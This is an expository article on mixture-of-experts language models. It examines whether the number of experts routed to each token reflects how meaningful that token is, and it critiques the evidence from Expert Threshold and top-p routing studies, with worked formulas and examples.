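# Does the number of experts per token show which content a language model treats as rich in meaning?

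## Counting the experts that process each token

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, groups of digits, symbols or stretches of whitespace. Many of the largest models now have a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which some or all layers contain many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Most of these models run the same number of experts for every token, but in others the number varies, so we can ask which tokens get more experts and whether the difference is related to meaning.

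In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted the experts that processed each token in passages from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Numbers such as "48", operators such as "/" and "=", and variable names in code had high counts, while function words (grammatical words like "the" and "of") and whitespace had low ones. They took this to mean that experts "preferentially process semantically rich tokens". But *ProbMoE* (2026), which tested a different router that also varies the number of experts per token, found numerals among the tokens that typically get fewer experts. Both observations can be correct because the models differ, but they cannot both show that language models generally use more experts for tokens that are rich in meaning,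 at least if numbers are rich in meaning in one model and not in the other.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

At each layer, every token position has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents it. This vector has 768 entries in the smaller of Sun and colleagues' two models and 7,168 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from 2026. At first the vector depends only on the token, but each layer's attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, so the "48" in one sentence soon has a different hidden state from the "48" in another.

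After attention, an ordinary layer passes the hidden state through one feed-forward network, which an MoE layer replaces with a set of feed-forward networks called experts. As *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes, all tokens usually go through the same attention, then a router activates the experts with the highest affinity for each token, and the layer combines their outputs in a weighted sum.

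The router is a much simpler device than its name suggests. Write $x_t$ for the hidden state at position $t$. For expert $i$ the router holds a vector of learned weights $w_i$ and computes a score, the router logit:

$$r_{t,i} = w_i \cdot x_t$$

Some models add a constant to each expert's score. The score is high when the hidden state points roughly in the direction of $w_i$, and low or negative when it points elsewhere. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a single linear map of this kind is the standard router in current open-weight MoE language models.

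A selection rule then turns the scores into a row of zeros and ones. Let $z_{t,i}$ be 1 if expert $i$ runs for token $t$ and 0 if it does not. Each expert that runs also has a gate value $p_{t,i}$, the weight on its output. With $E_i(x_t)$ for the output of expert $i$, the layer produces

$$y_t = \sum_i z_{t,i}\, p_{t,i}\, E_i(x_t)$$

If experts 1 and 3 run with gate values 0.7 and 0.2, then $y_t = 0.7\,E_1(x_t) + 0.2\,E_3(x_t)$. The model adds this vector to the hidden state and goes on to the next layer. It never computes the output of an expert with $z_{t,i} = 0$. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that this design lets a model hold a very large pool of experts while the computation needed to run it depends on the few that are active.

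Gate values come in two common forms, and the form affects what a count of experts can mean. Sun and colleagues compute each gate separately, as $p_{t,i} = 1/(1+e^{-r_{t,i}})$, so every gate lies between 0 and 1, and the gates of a token with many experts can add up to more than those of a token with one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives a general formula for the field in which the gates of the selected experts always sum to 1, so adding an expert leaves less weight for the others.

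Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. The counts below leave them out because they add the same number for every token and so can't distinguish one token from another. Conventions differ, and *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes the $S$ shared experts in its total of $K$ active experts, so the router picks only the remaining $K - S$.

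### Layer fanout and total fanout

The number of routed experts that run for a token in one layer is its layer fanout, $\sum_i z_{t,i}$. Summing over all MoE layers, with the layer number $l$ as a superscript, gives the total fanout:

$$F_t = \sum_l \sum_i z_{t,i}^{(l)}$$

This example shows how the numbers are calculated, using an invented model with three MoE layers of four experts each. Each group of four digits gives $z$ for experts 1 to 4.

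| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer fanouts | Total fanout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 48 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| / | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| = | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 |

Here "48" has five times the total fanout of "the", which passes through two layers without any routed expert. The tokens "/" and "=" both have a total of 3, although one gets an expert in every layer and the other gets all three in the middle layer. A picture that colours tokens by total fanout would give these two the same colour.

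The table has twelve ones for twelve combinations of token and layer, so the average is one routed expert per token per layer. Sun and colleagues target the same average in their models, which have 16 routed experts to choose from. Their twelve-layer model has an ordinary first layer and eleven MoE layers, so total fanout averages about 11 and could in principle range from 0 to 176. This makes the counts relative. If numbers get more experts than average, some other tokens must get fewer, so a high count on "48" reflects the rest of the text as much as "48" itself.

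Adding up a column, rather than a row, gives an expert's load, which is the number of tokens it processes. In layer 1, expert 1 processes two tokens and expert 4 processes none. Engineers care about load because experts often sit on different processors, and an overloaded one delays the rest. But a model can have perfectly even loads and still use very different numbers of experts for different tokens.

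### Why a fixed count settles nothing

Under fixed top-k routing, the selection rule takes the $k$ highest scores for each token and runs those experts. Every row then has exactly $k$ ones in every layer. With $L$ MoE layers,

$$F_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} k = kL$$

for every token, whatever its hidden state. In the invented model, top-1 routing would give "the", "48", "/" and "=" a total fanout of 3 each. The router could still send numbers to different experts from function words, and in that sense treat them differently. It could not give them more.

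So the question about numbers and function words arises only where the rule lets the count vary. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) reviews several of the many rules that do, including thresholds on the scores, a learned $k$ for each token, and null experts, which fill a slot but compute nothing. The count does not have to vary during training. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applied a variable rule at inference, with the model's default $k$ as the ceiling, so some tokens got fewer experts than usual and none got more.

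### Which released models vary the count

Most large released models still use fixed top-k routing. Li's August 2026 survey describes it as central to the mainstream design, and the reports on this year's largest open models support this.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The smaller, Flash, has 256 routed experts in each layer and the larger, Pro, has 384. Both run 6 of them per token, along with 1 shared expert. In the first three layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts regardless of the hidden state, but the number is still 6. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, runs 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, according to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026). Kimi's model card also lists 2 shared experts and one layer without routing. A proposed change to the model's code, Hugging Face's *Optimize MoE routing counts with torch.bincount*, likewise relies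 on a top-k operation selecting 16 distinct experts per token.

The main exceptions are the LongCat models from the Chinese company Meituan. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduced LongCat-Flash-Lite, whose router always selects 12 experts per token from a pool of 256 real experts and 128 zero-computation experts, which pass the vector on unchanged. Only the real experts count toward the fanout, so it varies by token, and the number of active parameters varies with it, from 2.9 to 4.5 billion. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a research model with the same pool and the same 12 selections, with a target average of 8 real experts per token. Li's survey also lists the much larger LongCat-2.0 as variable, with 33 to 56 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion.

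| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Layer fanout | Total fanout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 258 for every token (43 layers) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 366 for every token (61 layers) |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1,472 for every token (92 layers) |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 256, plus 128 that do nothing | 0 to 12 | varies |

As released, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use the same total number of experts for every token, so the count can't show how they treat numbers in a text, or any other content. The evidence has to come from the LongCat family and from research models, most of which are far smaller.

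### What a high count could mean

Now suppose the count does vary and is high for "48". People may conclude that the model does more computation at that position, that the position matters more to the model's output, or that the model treats "48" as meaningful. Only the first conclusion follows from the definition of fanout.

Each expert is a feed-forward network, so running more experts takes more arithmetic. The total doesn't grow in proportion to the number of routed experts, because attention and the shared experts take the same amount of computation however many routed experts run. In Sun and colleagues' models, each expert is half as wide as the feed-forward network of an ordinary layer, and one shared expert always runs. A token with no routed expert therefore gets half the feed-forward arithmetic of an ordinary layer, a token with one gets the same amount, and a token with three gets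 twice as much. The count is also a fair measure only if the experts are the same size. *Slicing and Dicing* studies layers that mix experts of different sizes, where two small experts may take less computation than one large one.

Gate values are not part of this count. They change from token to token even under fixed top-k routing, but an expert with a weight of 0.9 takes no more computation than one with a weight of 0.1. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) makes the general point that token-dependent coefficients count as conditional computation only when they change what the model later executes. In the formula for $y_t$, $z$ rather than $p$ changes what the model executes.

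Fanout does not measure how much a token's experts affect the output, because it ignores their gate values and the directions of the vectors they produce. Suppose that in layer 1 of the invented model, the two experts for "48" have gate values of 0.2 and 0.1, while the single expert for "the" has 0.9. If all the experts produce vectors of about the same length, the layer changes the hidden state of "the" at least three times as much as that of "48". The difference is larger if the two vectors for "48" point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

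The number of experts may still loosely indicate how much a token's hidden state changes. Sun and colleagues point out that a higher score means both a stronger match between token and expert and, through the gate, a larger contribution from that expert. In their model, experts that run should therefore have fairly large gates, and tokens with many experts should change more. The link is loose because the score needed for selection differs between experts, and it is looser still where the gates sum to 1. A large change in a hidden state also doesn't guarantee a change in what the model predicts. Testing for that requires running the token through other experts, or fewer, and seeing how the loss changes, where the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* gives the basis for such a test, because with the model's parameters held fixed, the loss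 at a position depends only on which experts run.

It is even harder to infer from the number of experts that the model treats a token as rich in meaning. A router logit is the dot product of a hidden state with a learned direction, and the hidden state carries many kinds of information, such as the token's identity, frequency, position and preceding context. Any of these could raise the scores. The model is also predicting the next token. At the "=" in a calculation, the next token is the result, so extra experts there may have more to do with calculating the result than with the equals sign itself.

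Li has a similar concern about which experts run, rather than how many. Li thinks routing often reflects a combination of a token's form, syntax, position and language, even though labels like "mathematical expert" or "code expert" are intuitive. Li would like to see causal tests instead of pictures of which words go to which experts. For counts, a useful test would keep the token the same and change its role. It could compare "48" as a quantity needed to solve a problem with "48" as an irrelevant page number, at a similar place in the text and with the next token about equally easy to predict.

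## The Expert Threshold model, where the claim was made

Sun and colleagues built Expert Threshold (ET) routing to vary the number of experts per token while spreading tokens evenly over the experts, in a model that can still generate text one token at a time. The remark about semantically rich tokens is a by-product of that work and appears in an appendix, next to pictures of a few passages. The routing rule determines some features of the expert counts regardless of what the tokens mean. It grew out of two older rules, token choice and expert choice.

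### Token choice and expert choice

Token choice, in which the layer ranks the experts for each token, usually takes the form of fixed top-k routing. Nothing in it keeps the load even, so one popular expert may end up with most of the tokens. Sun and colleagues describe the ideal assignment as the one that makes the total score of all selected pairs,

$$\sum_t \sum_i z_{t,i}\, r_{t,i},$$

as large as possible while giving every token the same number of experts and every expert the same number of tokens. Exact methods for this problem take on the order of $N^3$ steps for $N$ tokens, which is hopeless for a training batch of half a million. Developers therefore keep the fixed count and push the loads towards balance in some cheaper way. Many add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*,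 instead add a bias to each expert's score before the ranking. After every batch they lower the bias of overloaded experts and raise that of underloaded ones.

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, gave up the fixed count and kept the even load. In their method, expert choice, the layer ranks the tokens for each expert rather than the experts for each token. With $n$ tokens in the batch, $e$ experts and a chosen average of $c$ experts per token, each expert processes the

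$$k = \frac{n \times c}{e}$$

tokens that score highest with it. The invented scores below show the difference for four tokens and four experts. The average is one expert per token, so $k = 4 \times 1 / 4 = 1$.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Fanout, token choice | Fanout, expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 48 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
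| / | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| = | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Token choice sends all four tokens to expert 1, which has the highest score in every row, and leaves the other three experts idle. Expert choice compares the scores within each column. Experts 1, 3 and 4 all take "48", expert 2 takes "/", and no routed expert processes "the" or "=".

In a model with 64 experts and an average of two per token, Zhou and colleagues found that most tokens got one or two experts, 23% got three or four, and about 3% got more than four. They suggested that this could benefit "important tokens", so the idea that the count follows importance is as old as the method. But they reported how many tokens got each count, not which tokens.

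One experiment capped the number of experts per token to test whether varying it helps. With a cap of two, the average score on 11 language-understanding tasks fell from 84.0 to 83.2. With a cap of three, it stayed at 84.0. Since the average count was also two, a cap of two leaves almost no room for variation, so the comparison comes close to isolating the benefit of a varying count. An ordinary top-2 model of the same size scored 82.2. On these figures, a little over half of the 1.8-point improvement over top-2 routing did not come from varying the count, and the reported error margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points are not small compared with the remaining 0.8 points.

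### Why expert choice needs future tokens

In the table, expert 4 takes "48" with a score of only 0.2, because no other token scores higher with that expert. If the text had continued with a different token in place of "=", and that token had scored 0.5 with expert 4, the expert would have taken it instead of "48". The token "48" would then have had two experts instead of three, so a change later in the text would have changed the computation at an earlier position.

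When a model generates text, the later tokens don't exist yet, so "48" can't be ranked against them. Zhou and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their method. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *Mixture-of-Depths*, with a model whose tokens can skip whole layers. One of their solutions was a small extra network that uses a token's own hidden state to predict whether the token would have made the top $k$. Its accuracy quickly reached 99%.

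There is a problem in training too, because the routing can pass information backwards. If the choice of experts at one position depends on the next token, the model can learn to read that token from the choice instead of predicting it. Wang and colleagues calculated how much information could travel this way. With an average of $K$ experts per token, making up a fraction $R$ of all the experts, one layer can carry more than

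$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. For 2 experts out of 16 that is $2 \log_2 7$, or about 5.6 bits, and nine such layers can carry about 50. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits.

They also tested for the leak by training a model with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changing the size of the pool within which each expert ranks its tokens. With pools of 512 tokens, a quarter of a training sequence, the loss was about 10% lower than it should have been. Pools of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens showed no such drop. When they shuffled the tokens before forming the small pools, so that a token no longer competed with the tokens that followed it, the drop disappeared. *Slicing and Dicing* gives this leak as one of its reasons for using only token choice in its own experiments, and also objects that expert choice drops some tokens altogether.

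Sun and colleagues add a tighter limit that explains why only the small pool caused trouble. The top $k$ tokens are those that score at or above a cutoff, the $k$-th highest score. Once the cutoff is known, whether a token is chosen depends only on its own score. Any information from the future must therefore come through the cutoff, which a computer stores in a fixed number of bits, such as 16. Sixteen experts with 16-bit cutoffs can leak at most 256 bits per layer over the whole pool. That is half a bit per token in a pool of 512, and about 0.0005 bits per token in a pool of 524,288.

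### A threshold in place of a ranking

The larger the pool, the less any one token can move the cutoff. ET takes this to the limit and replaces the cutoff of a particular batch with a fixed one that stands for all of the training text. Each expert still has to process its share of the tokens, but only on average over the data. Written as an optimisation problem, the rule should maximise the expected total score,

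$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i z_{t,i}\, r_{t,i}\Big], \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[z_{t,i}] = \tfrac{1}{16} \text{ for every expert } i.$$

The fraction is 1/16 because the models have 16 routed experts and aim for an average of one per token.

No condition now links one expert to another, so we can solve the problem for each expert separately. Suppose an expert's selection includes a token with a score of 0.3 and leaves out one with a score of 0.8. Swapping them raises the total score and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. In the best selection no such swap is possible, which means that it consists of all the tokens above some cutoff $c_i$. To let through one token in sixteen, $c_i$ must be the score that 93.75% of tokens fail to exceed. The rule is then

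$$z_{t,i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{t,i} > c_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nobody can compute $c_i$ exactly, since the scores change throughout training and the data are too large to rank at once. Sun and colleagues estimate it with a moving average. For each training batch, the algorithm compares every score with the current threshold and routes the tokens accordingly. Only afterwards does it find the batch's own cutoff $q_i$, the $k$-th highest score for expert $i$, and move the threshold slightly towards it:

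$$c_i \leftarrow 0.999\, c_i + 0.001\, q_i$$

A batch has 524,288 tokens, and $k$ is one sixteenth of that, 32,768. If the threshold is 1.000 and the batch's cutoff is 1.200, the new threshold is 1.0002. The threshold is a moving average of the cutoffs that effectively covers about 1,000 batches, or some 500 million tokens. After training, the thresholds stay fixed, and a token's routing depends on its own hidden state and these thresholds.

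In the invented example, suppose the thresholds for experts 1 to 4 are 1.0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Then "the" gets no routed expert, since its score of 0.9 with expert 1 is just below the threshold. The token "48" gets experts 1, 3 and 4, while "/" gets experts 1 and 2. The token "=" gets only expert 2, where its score of 0.5 is enough, even though it scores highest with expert 1, at 0.7.

A token therefore gets many experts when it scores well with many of them relative to other tokens' scores with the same experts, so high scores alone are not enough. As Sun and colleagues point out, the threshold works much like the bias of Wang and colleagues. ET selects an expert when $r_{t,i} - c_i > 0$, where the correction $-c_i$ makes a popular expert harder to reach. Token choice with a bias selects a fixed number of experts with the highest corrected scores, whereas ET selects every expert with a positive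 corrected score.

#### Warmup and capacity limits

Early in training the scores shift quickly, and a moving average over 1,000 batches lags far behind them. Most tokens then fall below the thresholds, and the experts get too few tokens to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore use expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, about a fifth of the training run, while the moving average runs in the background. Then they switch to thresholds. They call this warmup crucial, but the evidence is mixed. Without it the 12-layer model reached the same loss, 2.844, although its score on CORE, a collection of benchmark tasks, was 16.9 instead of 19.9.

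During training only, the layer also limits how many tokens each expert gets. It drops the excess if an expert gets more than 1.5 times its share of a batch, and adds tokens if an expert gets less than half its share. This keeps the processors from running out of memory. Sun and colleagues found that these limits rarely applied after the warmup, so the expert counts on a test passage should follow the same rule as the counts in training.

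#### Gates that do not sum to one

The layer adds the gated outputs of the selected experts and does not rescale the sum. In the example, the gates of "48" are 0.83, 0.77 and 0.55, which add up to 2.15, while the single gate of "=" is 0.62. Sun and colleagues expected such differences in scale to make training unstable. They tried normalising the sum by the fanout, but this raised the loss by 0.04. They suspect that normalisation made each expert's contribution unpredictable, because its weight then depended on how many other experts ran.

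The router also learns through the gates. The comparison with $c_i$ gives a zero or a one, and a tiny change in a score almost never flips it, so the comparison itself gives no useful training signal. Raposo and colleagues explain that, in their own model, multiplying a block's output by the router's weight lets training adjust that weight. In ET, if an expert's output helps with a token, training raises that token's score, which makes the gate larger and keeps the token above the threshold. The distribution of scores is roughly bell-shaped, with a heavier tail on the right. Sun and colleagues think this is because tokens above the threshold get a reinforcing signal that pushes their scores higher.

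This procedure doesn't directly reward the model for giving more experts to important tokens. A token gets a high count when several experts have each learned to score it highly, for whatever reason.

### What the rule fixes about the counts

On training text, each of the 16 experts runs for one token in sixteen, so the average layer fanout is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{16} z_{t,i}\Big] = 16 \times \frac{1}{16} = 1.$$

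This holds whether the experts tend to take the same tokens or different ones. In practice, each expert ran for about 6.5% of tokens rather than 6.25%, an average of 1.04 experts per token per layer. The counts would vary somewhat around this average by chance even if they were unrelated to content.

The average of 1 expert per token holds across the training text, not within each passage. The thresholds don't adjust to the passage, so if the tokens of a maths problem score higher than usual, the whole problem gets more experts than usual. In the example with thresholds, four tokens use six experts, an average of 1.5. The average could not rise this way under expert choice, because every batch has the same number of places. A dark patch in a picture of an ET model could therefore mean that one token stands out from its neighbours, or that the whole passage is of a kind that gets many experts.

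Sun and colleagues have the data to separate these. To study specialisation, they measured the share of GSM8K and HumanEval tokens that each expert processes in each layer. Some experts handled a lot of code and little maths, or the reverse. Adding up the 16 shares in a layer would give the average layer fanout for maths or for code, but Sun and colleagues do not report these sums.

The fixed average also limits the expert counts of common tokens much more than those of rare ones. Suppose that 2% of the training tokens are numbers and that they get four experts per layer on average. The other 98% can still average about 0.94. If function words made up 30% of the text, they could not average four, because they alone would contribute 1.2 to the overall average, which is fixed at one.

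### The trained models

Sun and colleagues trained two sizes of ET model with Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source codebase for small language models. The smaller has 12 layers and 575 million parameters, of which about 195 million are active for an average token. The larger has 20 layers and 2.4 billion parameters, of which about 561 million are active. The first layer is again an ordinary one, so total fanout averages about 19 over the larger model's 19 MoE layers.

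The smaller model was trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the larger on 11.2 billion. Both the models and their training sets are small by current standards, and FineWeb-Edu contains far less code and worked arithmetic than the training data of a modern commercial model. Since each threshold reflects the training text, the number of experts per token on a page of Python depends on how rare such pages were in that text.

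The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. For expert choice, the number of tokens in the ranking pool is in brackets. The expert-choice models used stored thresholds at evaluation, so none of the results rely on future tokens.

| Model | Loss, 12 layers | Loss, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without routing | 3.002 | 2.751 |
| Token choice with a load penalty | 2.892 | 2.687 |
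| Expert choice (2,000) | 2.910 | – |
| Expert choice (64,000 and 256,000) | 2.841 | 2.621 |
| Expert Threshold | 2.844 | 2.620 |

ET's loss is lower than token choice's by 0.067 in the larger model and by about 0.05 in the smaller one. In the larger model, this reduces perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, from 14.7 to 13.7. Sun and colleagues report that the larger ET model reached the same loss as token choice with 1.6 times fewer training tokens. It also scored 25.1 on CORE, against 22.3 for token choice, but CORE scores vary a good deal at this scale. For example, removing the shared expert from one expert-choice model changed its loss by only 0.02 but lowered its CORE score from 19.9 to 16.3.

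The gain in loss shows that ET is a good routing rule for models of this size, but it is weak evidence about the tokens with high expert counts. ET differs from token choice in both its load balance and its varying counts, and Sun and colleagues did not run a capped version, as Zhou and colleagues did, to separate the two effects. Even if the gain came entirely from varying the count, it would not show which tokens benefited.

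### The coloured passages

The evidence about particular tokens consists of pictures. Sun and colleagues ran passages from GSM8K and HumanEval through the model and coloured each token by its total fanout. Other pictures show the fanout at each layer, or which experts ran for each token.

In the GSM8K passages, the tokens reported to have consistently the highest expert counts include "72" and "<<", as well as "48" and the operators. GSM8K solutions enclose each calculation in double angle brackets, as in `<<48/2=24>>`, so that a program can find it and work out the result. In the HumanEval passages, keywords also have high counts, and boilerplate has low ones.

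The token "<<" fits poorly with the idea of semantic richness because it is a formatting mark that stands for no quantity or operation. It marks the start of a calculation, and it must be very rare in educational web pages. Either fact could explain its high expert count, and the same explanation could apply to numbers and operators.

A word like "48" also has several uses. The quoted tokens fit a familiar GSM8K problem about someone who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, 72 altogether. "48" occurs five times across the problem and its solution. It appears once as a fact in the story and four times as an operand, because each of the two calculations is written once in plain text and once inside the brackets. If the extra experts reflect meaning, we might expect "48" to get more of them in the story than in a mechanical copy. Sun and colleagues discuss "48" as a single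 item and give no separate counts for its different uses.

Sun and colleagues also report no averages by class of token and no statistical test. One caption describes the fanout of numerical and code-specific tokens as "substantially higher" than that of function words, without giving a number. We don't know whether the difference is 20% or a factor of five, how many tokens of each kind the passages contain, or how they picked the passages. Averages would have been easy to compute, since the model produces a fanout for every token it processes and GSM8K alone has thousands of problems.

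Another of their results gives the pictures some support. They compared which experts ran for the same tokens at different stages of training, and the selection was more stable under ET than under expert choice with small pools for every pair of stages. The colours are therefore unlikely to be an accident of when training stopped.

#### The contradiction over punctuation

Sun and colleagues describe the counts on punctuation in two incompatible ways. In the appendix they write that "function words and punctuation receive minimal activation", and from this they conclude that experts prefer semantically rich tokens. In the main text, however, in the caption to a coloured GSM8K passage, they list punctuation, the ends of sentences and numerical results among the "structurally important tokens" that get more experts than ordinary content words. A short summary posted with the paper on Hugging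 Face also lists sentence boundaries and numerical results as the tokens that get more experts.

The appendix and the caption agree about numbers but disagree about almost everything else that matters for the claim. If the appendix is right, a full stop gets very few experts, and the ranking looks roughly like a ranking by meaning. If the caption is right, a full stop gets more experts than a word such as "clips" or "sold". Semantic richness cannot explain that, and the ranking looks more like one by position in the structure of the text.

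Some of the conflict could come from how tokens are labelled. A full stop at the end of a sentence may behave differently from a comma in the middle of one, and "=" could count as punctuation or as an operator. The passages also differ, since the appendix covers additional ones, and punctuation might have high expert counts in one problem and low counts in the next. If so, neither description holds for maths text in general, and the sentence about semantically rich tokens is based only on the passages shown.

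The high expert counts on numbers still hold as an observation about a handful of passages in one kind of model. They do not support the conclusion about meaning, because that conclusion also depends on the low counts on punctuation, which do not hold up.

### Fanout by position and by loss

Besides the pictures, Sun and colleagues plotted average fanout over many tokens by position and by loss, but not by kind of token. They compared ET with an expert-choice model that ranked tokens within a single sequence of about 2,000 tokens.

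Both models use more experts near the start of a sequence. At the first token, the expert-choice model has a mean fanout of about 10 out of 16 experts. This must be a figure per layer, because a total of 10 over all layers would be slightly below average. ET's mean fanout is about 2 at the first token and declines smoothly from there.

A sequence can begin with almost any word, so this effect has little to do with what the first token means. It more likely arises because the first token has no earlier positions to attend to, which gives its hidden state an unusual form. The effect is moderate in ET but still doubles the expert count. A fair comparison between numbers and function words would therefore have to use tokens at similar positions, which the coloured passages do not do.

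To see whether harder tokens get more experts, Sun and colleagues sorted tokens into bins by loss, which at a given position normally measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. In the expert-choice model with the small pool, fanout rises steadily with loss, both overall and in several layers. The curve for ET is flatter. They describe it in the text as peaking in the middle and then softening at higher loss, but in the caption as peaking early. The curves also differ between layers, with some rising where others fall.

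When the expert choice pool grows to 8,000 tokens, fanout rises much less steeply with loss. For the three remaining models (expert choice with pools of 64,000 and 512,000 tokens, and ET without the warmup), Sun and colleagues instead plotted mean loss at each fanout, layer by layer. They conclude that the relation "remains setup dependent", with substantial variation across models and depth.

All these models have the same layers, the same training text and the same average number of experts per token. They differ only in how the cutoff is set, and this changes whether difficult tokens get more experts. The link between difficulty and the number of experts is clearest in the routed model with the highest loss, so it is not good evidence that a model is using computation well.

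For ET, the flat curve is evidence against one simple explanation of the coloured passages, that numbers get many experts because the next token is hard for the model to predict. If that were the general rule, fanout should rise with loss throughout. But the curve averages over all kinds of text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of it, so a strong relation between fanout and loss within calculations might not show up.

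## Top-p routing, which adds experts when the router is unsure

In *Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, Huang, An and colleagues (2024) used top-p routing, which adds experts to a token until their combined router probability reaches a set threshold. They reported high expert counts for several tokens that look like pieces of mathematical notation. They attributed these counts to vagueness of meaning, which is nearly the opposite of the richness that Sun and colleagues proposed two years later.

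### From probabilities to a count

Huang and colleagues' model has 24 layers with 16 experts each. In every layer, the router turns its 16 scores for a token into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_{t,i} = \frac{e^{r_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_{t,j}}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The layer adds experts from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.4.

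If a token's highest probability is 0.45, that alone exceeds the threshold of 0.4, so the token gets one expert. If another token's highest probabilities are 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, the running sums are 0.15, 0.27, 0.35 and 0.41, so it gets four. Every token gets at least one expert and at most seven. It gets seven when all 16 probabilities are equal at 0.0625, because six of them add up to only 0.375.

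The count therefore measures how widely the router spreads probability over the experts, not how high the scores are overall. Adding 5 to all 16 of a token's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, but under Expert Threshold routing it could raise the token above many thresholds at once. Huang and colleagues describe a wide spread as low confidence, but the rule does not check whether one expert would have been enough.

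A high count also means more computation, but not necessarily more total weight on the experts' outputs. In Huang and colleagues' formula, each selected expert's gate is its probability. The gates of the token with four experts sum to 0.41, while the other token's single gate is 0.45.

#### The entropy penalty

A router trained this way can get more experts for a token by spreading its probabilities evenly. Huang and colleagues worried that training would exploit this, since more experts usually mean better predictions. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss, equal to 0.0001 times the entropy of the probabilities:

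$$H_t = -\sum_{i} P_{t,i} \ln P_{t,i}$$

Entropy is 0 when one expert has all the probability and $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ when all 16 have equal probability. The penalty pushes each token's probabilities towards a few experts, which lowers the number of experts the token uses. Training also used the common penalty for uneven loads across experts.

The average number of experts per token fell during training and was below 2 after 60 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. Huang and colleagues also varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 in the finished model. Scores on benchmark tasks dropped markedly at 0.1 and 0.2, but above a certain point, raising $p$ made little difference. The model can evidently add many more experts to a token without much benefit, so a high count is weak evidence that the token needed them.

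### The tokens with the most and fewest experts

To find out which tokens are difficult for the router, Huang and colleagues took a million tokens from each of the seven parts of RedPajama, the collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and other text they trained the model on. They then averaged the number of experts over all occurrences of each item in the model's vocabulary, keeping only items that occurred more than 10,000 times in the 7 million tokens.

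| | Examples | Complete words among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items with the most experts | tr, eq, mu, frac | 10 |
| 100 items with the fewest experts | to, that, and, show | 51 |

This is a better way to measure than colouring a few passages, because each average covers thousands of occurrences in different contexts. But at most 700 items can occur 10,000 times in 7 million tokens, so the two groups of 100 make up more than a quarter of the items that qualified, rather than the extremes of the full vocabulary of 32,000. Huang and colleagues also give no averages for individual items, so the difference between "frac" and "to" could be large or small.

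The published examples include no numbers. The model uses the Llama 2 tokeniser, which splits numbers into single digits, and all ten digits almost certainly passed the filter. Huang and colleagues do not say where the digits ranked.

### Word pieces or mathematical markup

Huang and colleagues concluded that tokens with uncertain meanings need more experts. Their example is "tr", which can begin "tree", "train", "trick" or "trouble". They reasoned that the model needs several experts to cover these unrelated meanings. The shares of complete words, 10 in one group and 51 in the other, fit this explanation.

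The examples fit it less well. In LaTeX, the markup language scientists use for formulas, "frac" is the command for a fraction and "mu" the command for the Greek letter μ, so both have definite meanings. "eq" is a common label for equations. Even "tr" is doubtful, because common words such as "tree" and "train" probably have their own tokens in this vocabulary, so "tr" would appear mostly elsewhere, including in formulas and the code for tables on web pages. The words "that" and "to" each have several grammatical uses, and "show" can be a noun or a verb, yet all three are in the group with the fewest experts.

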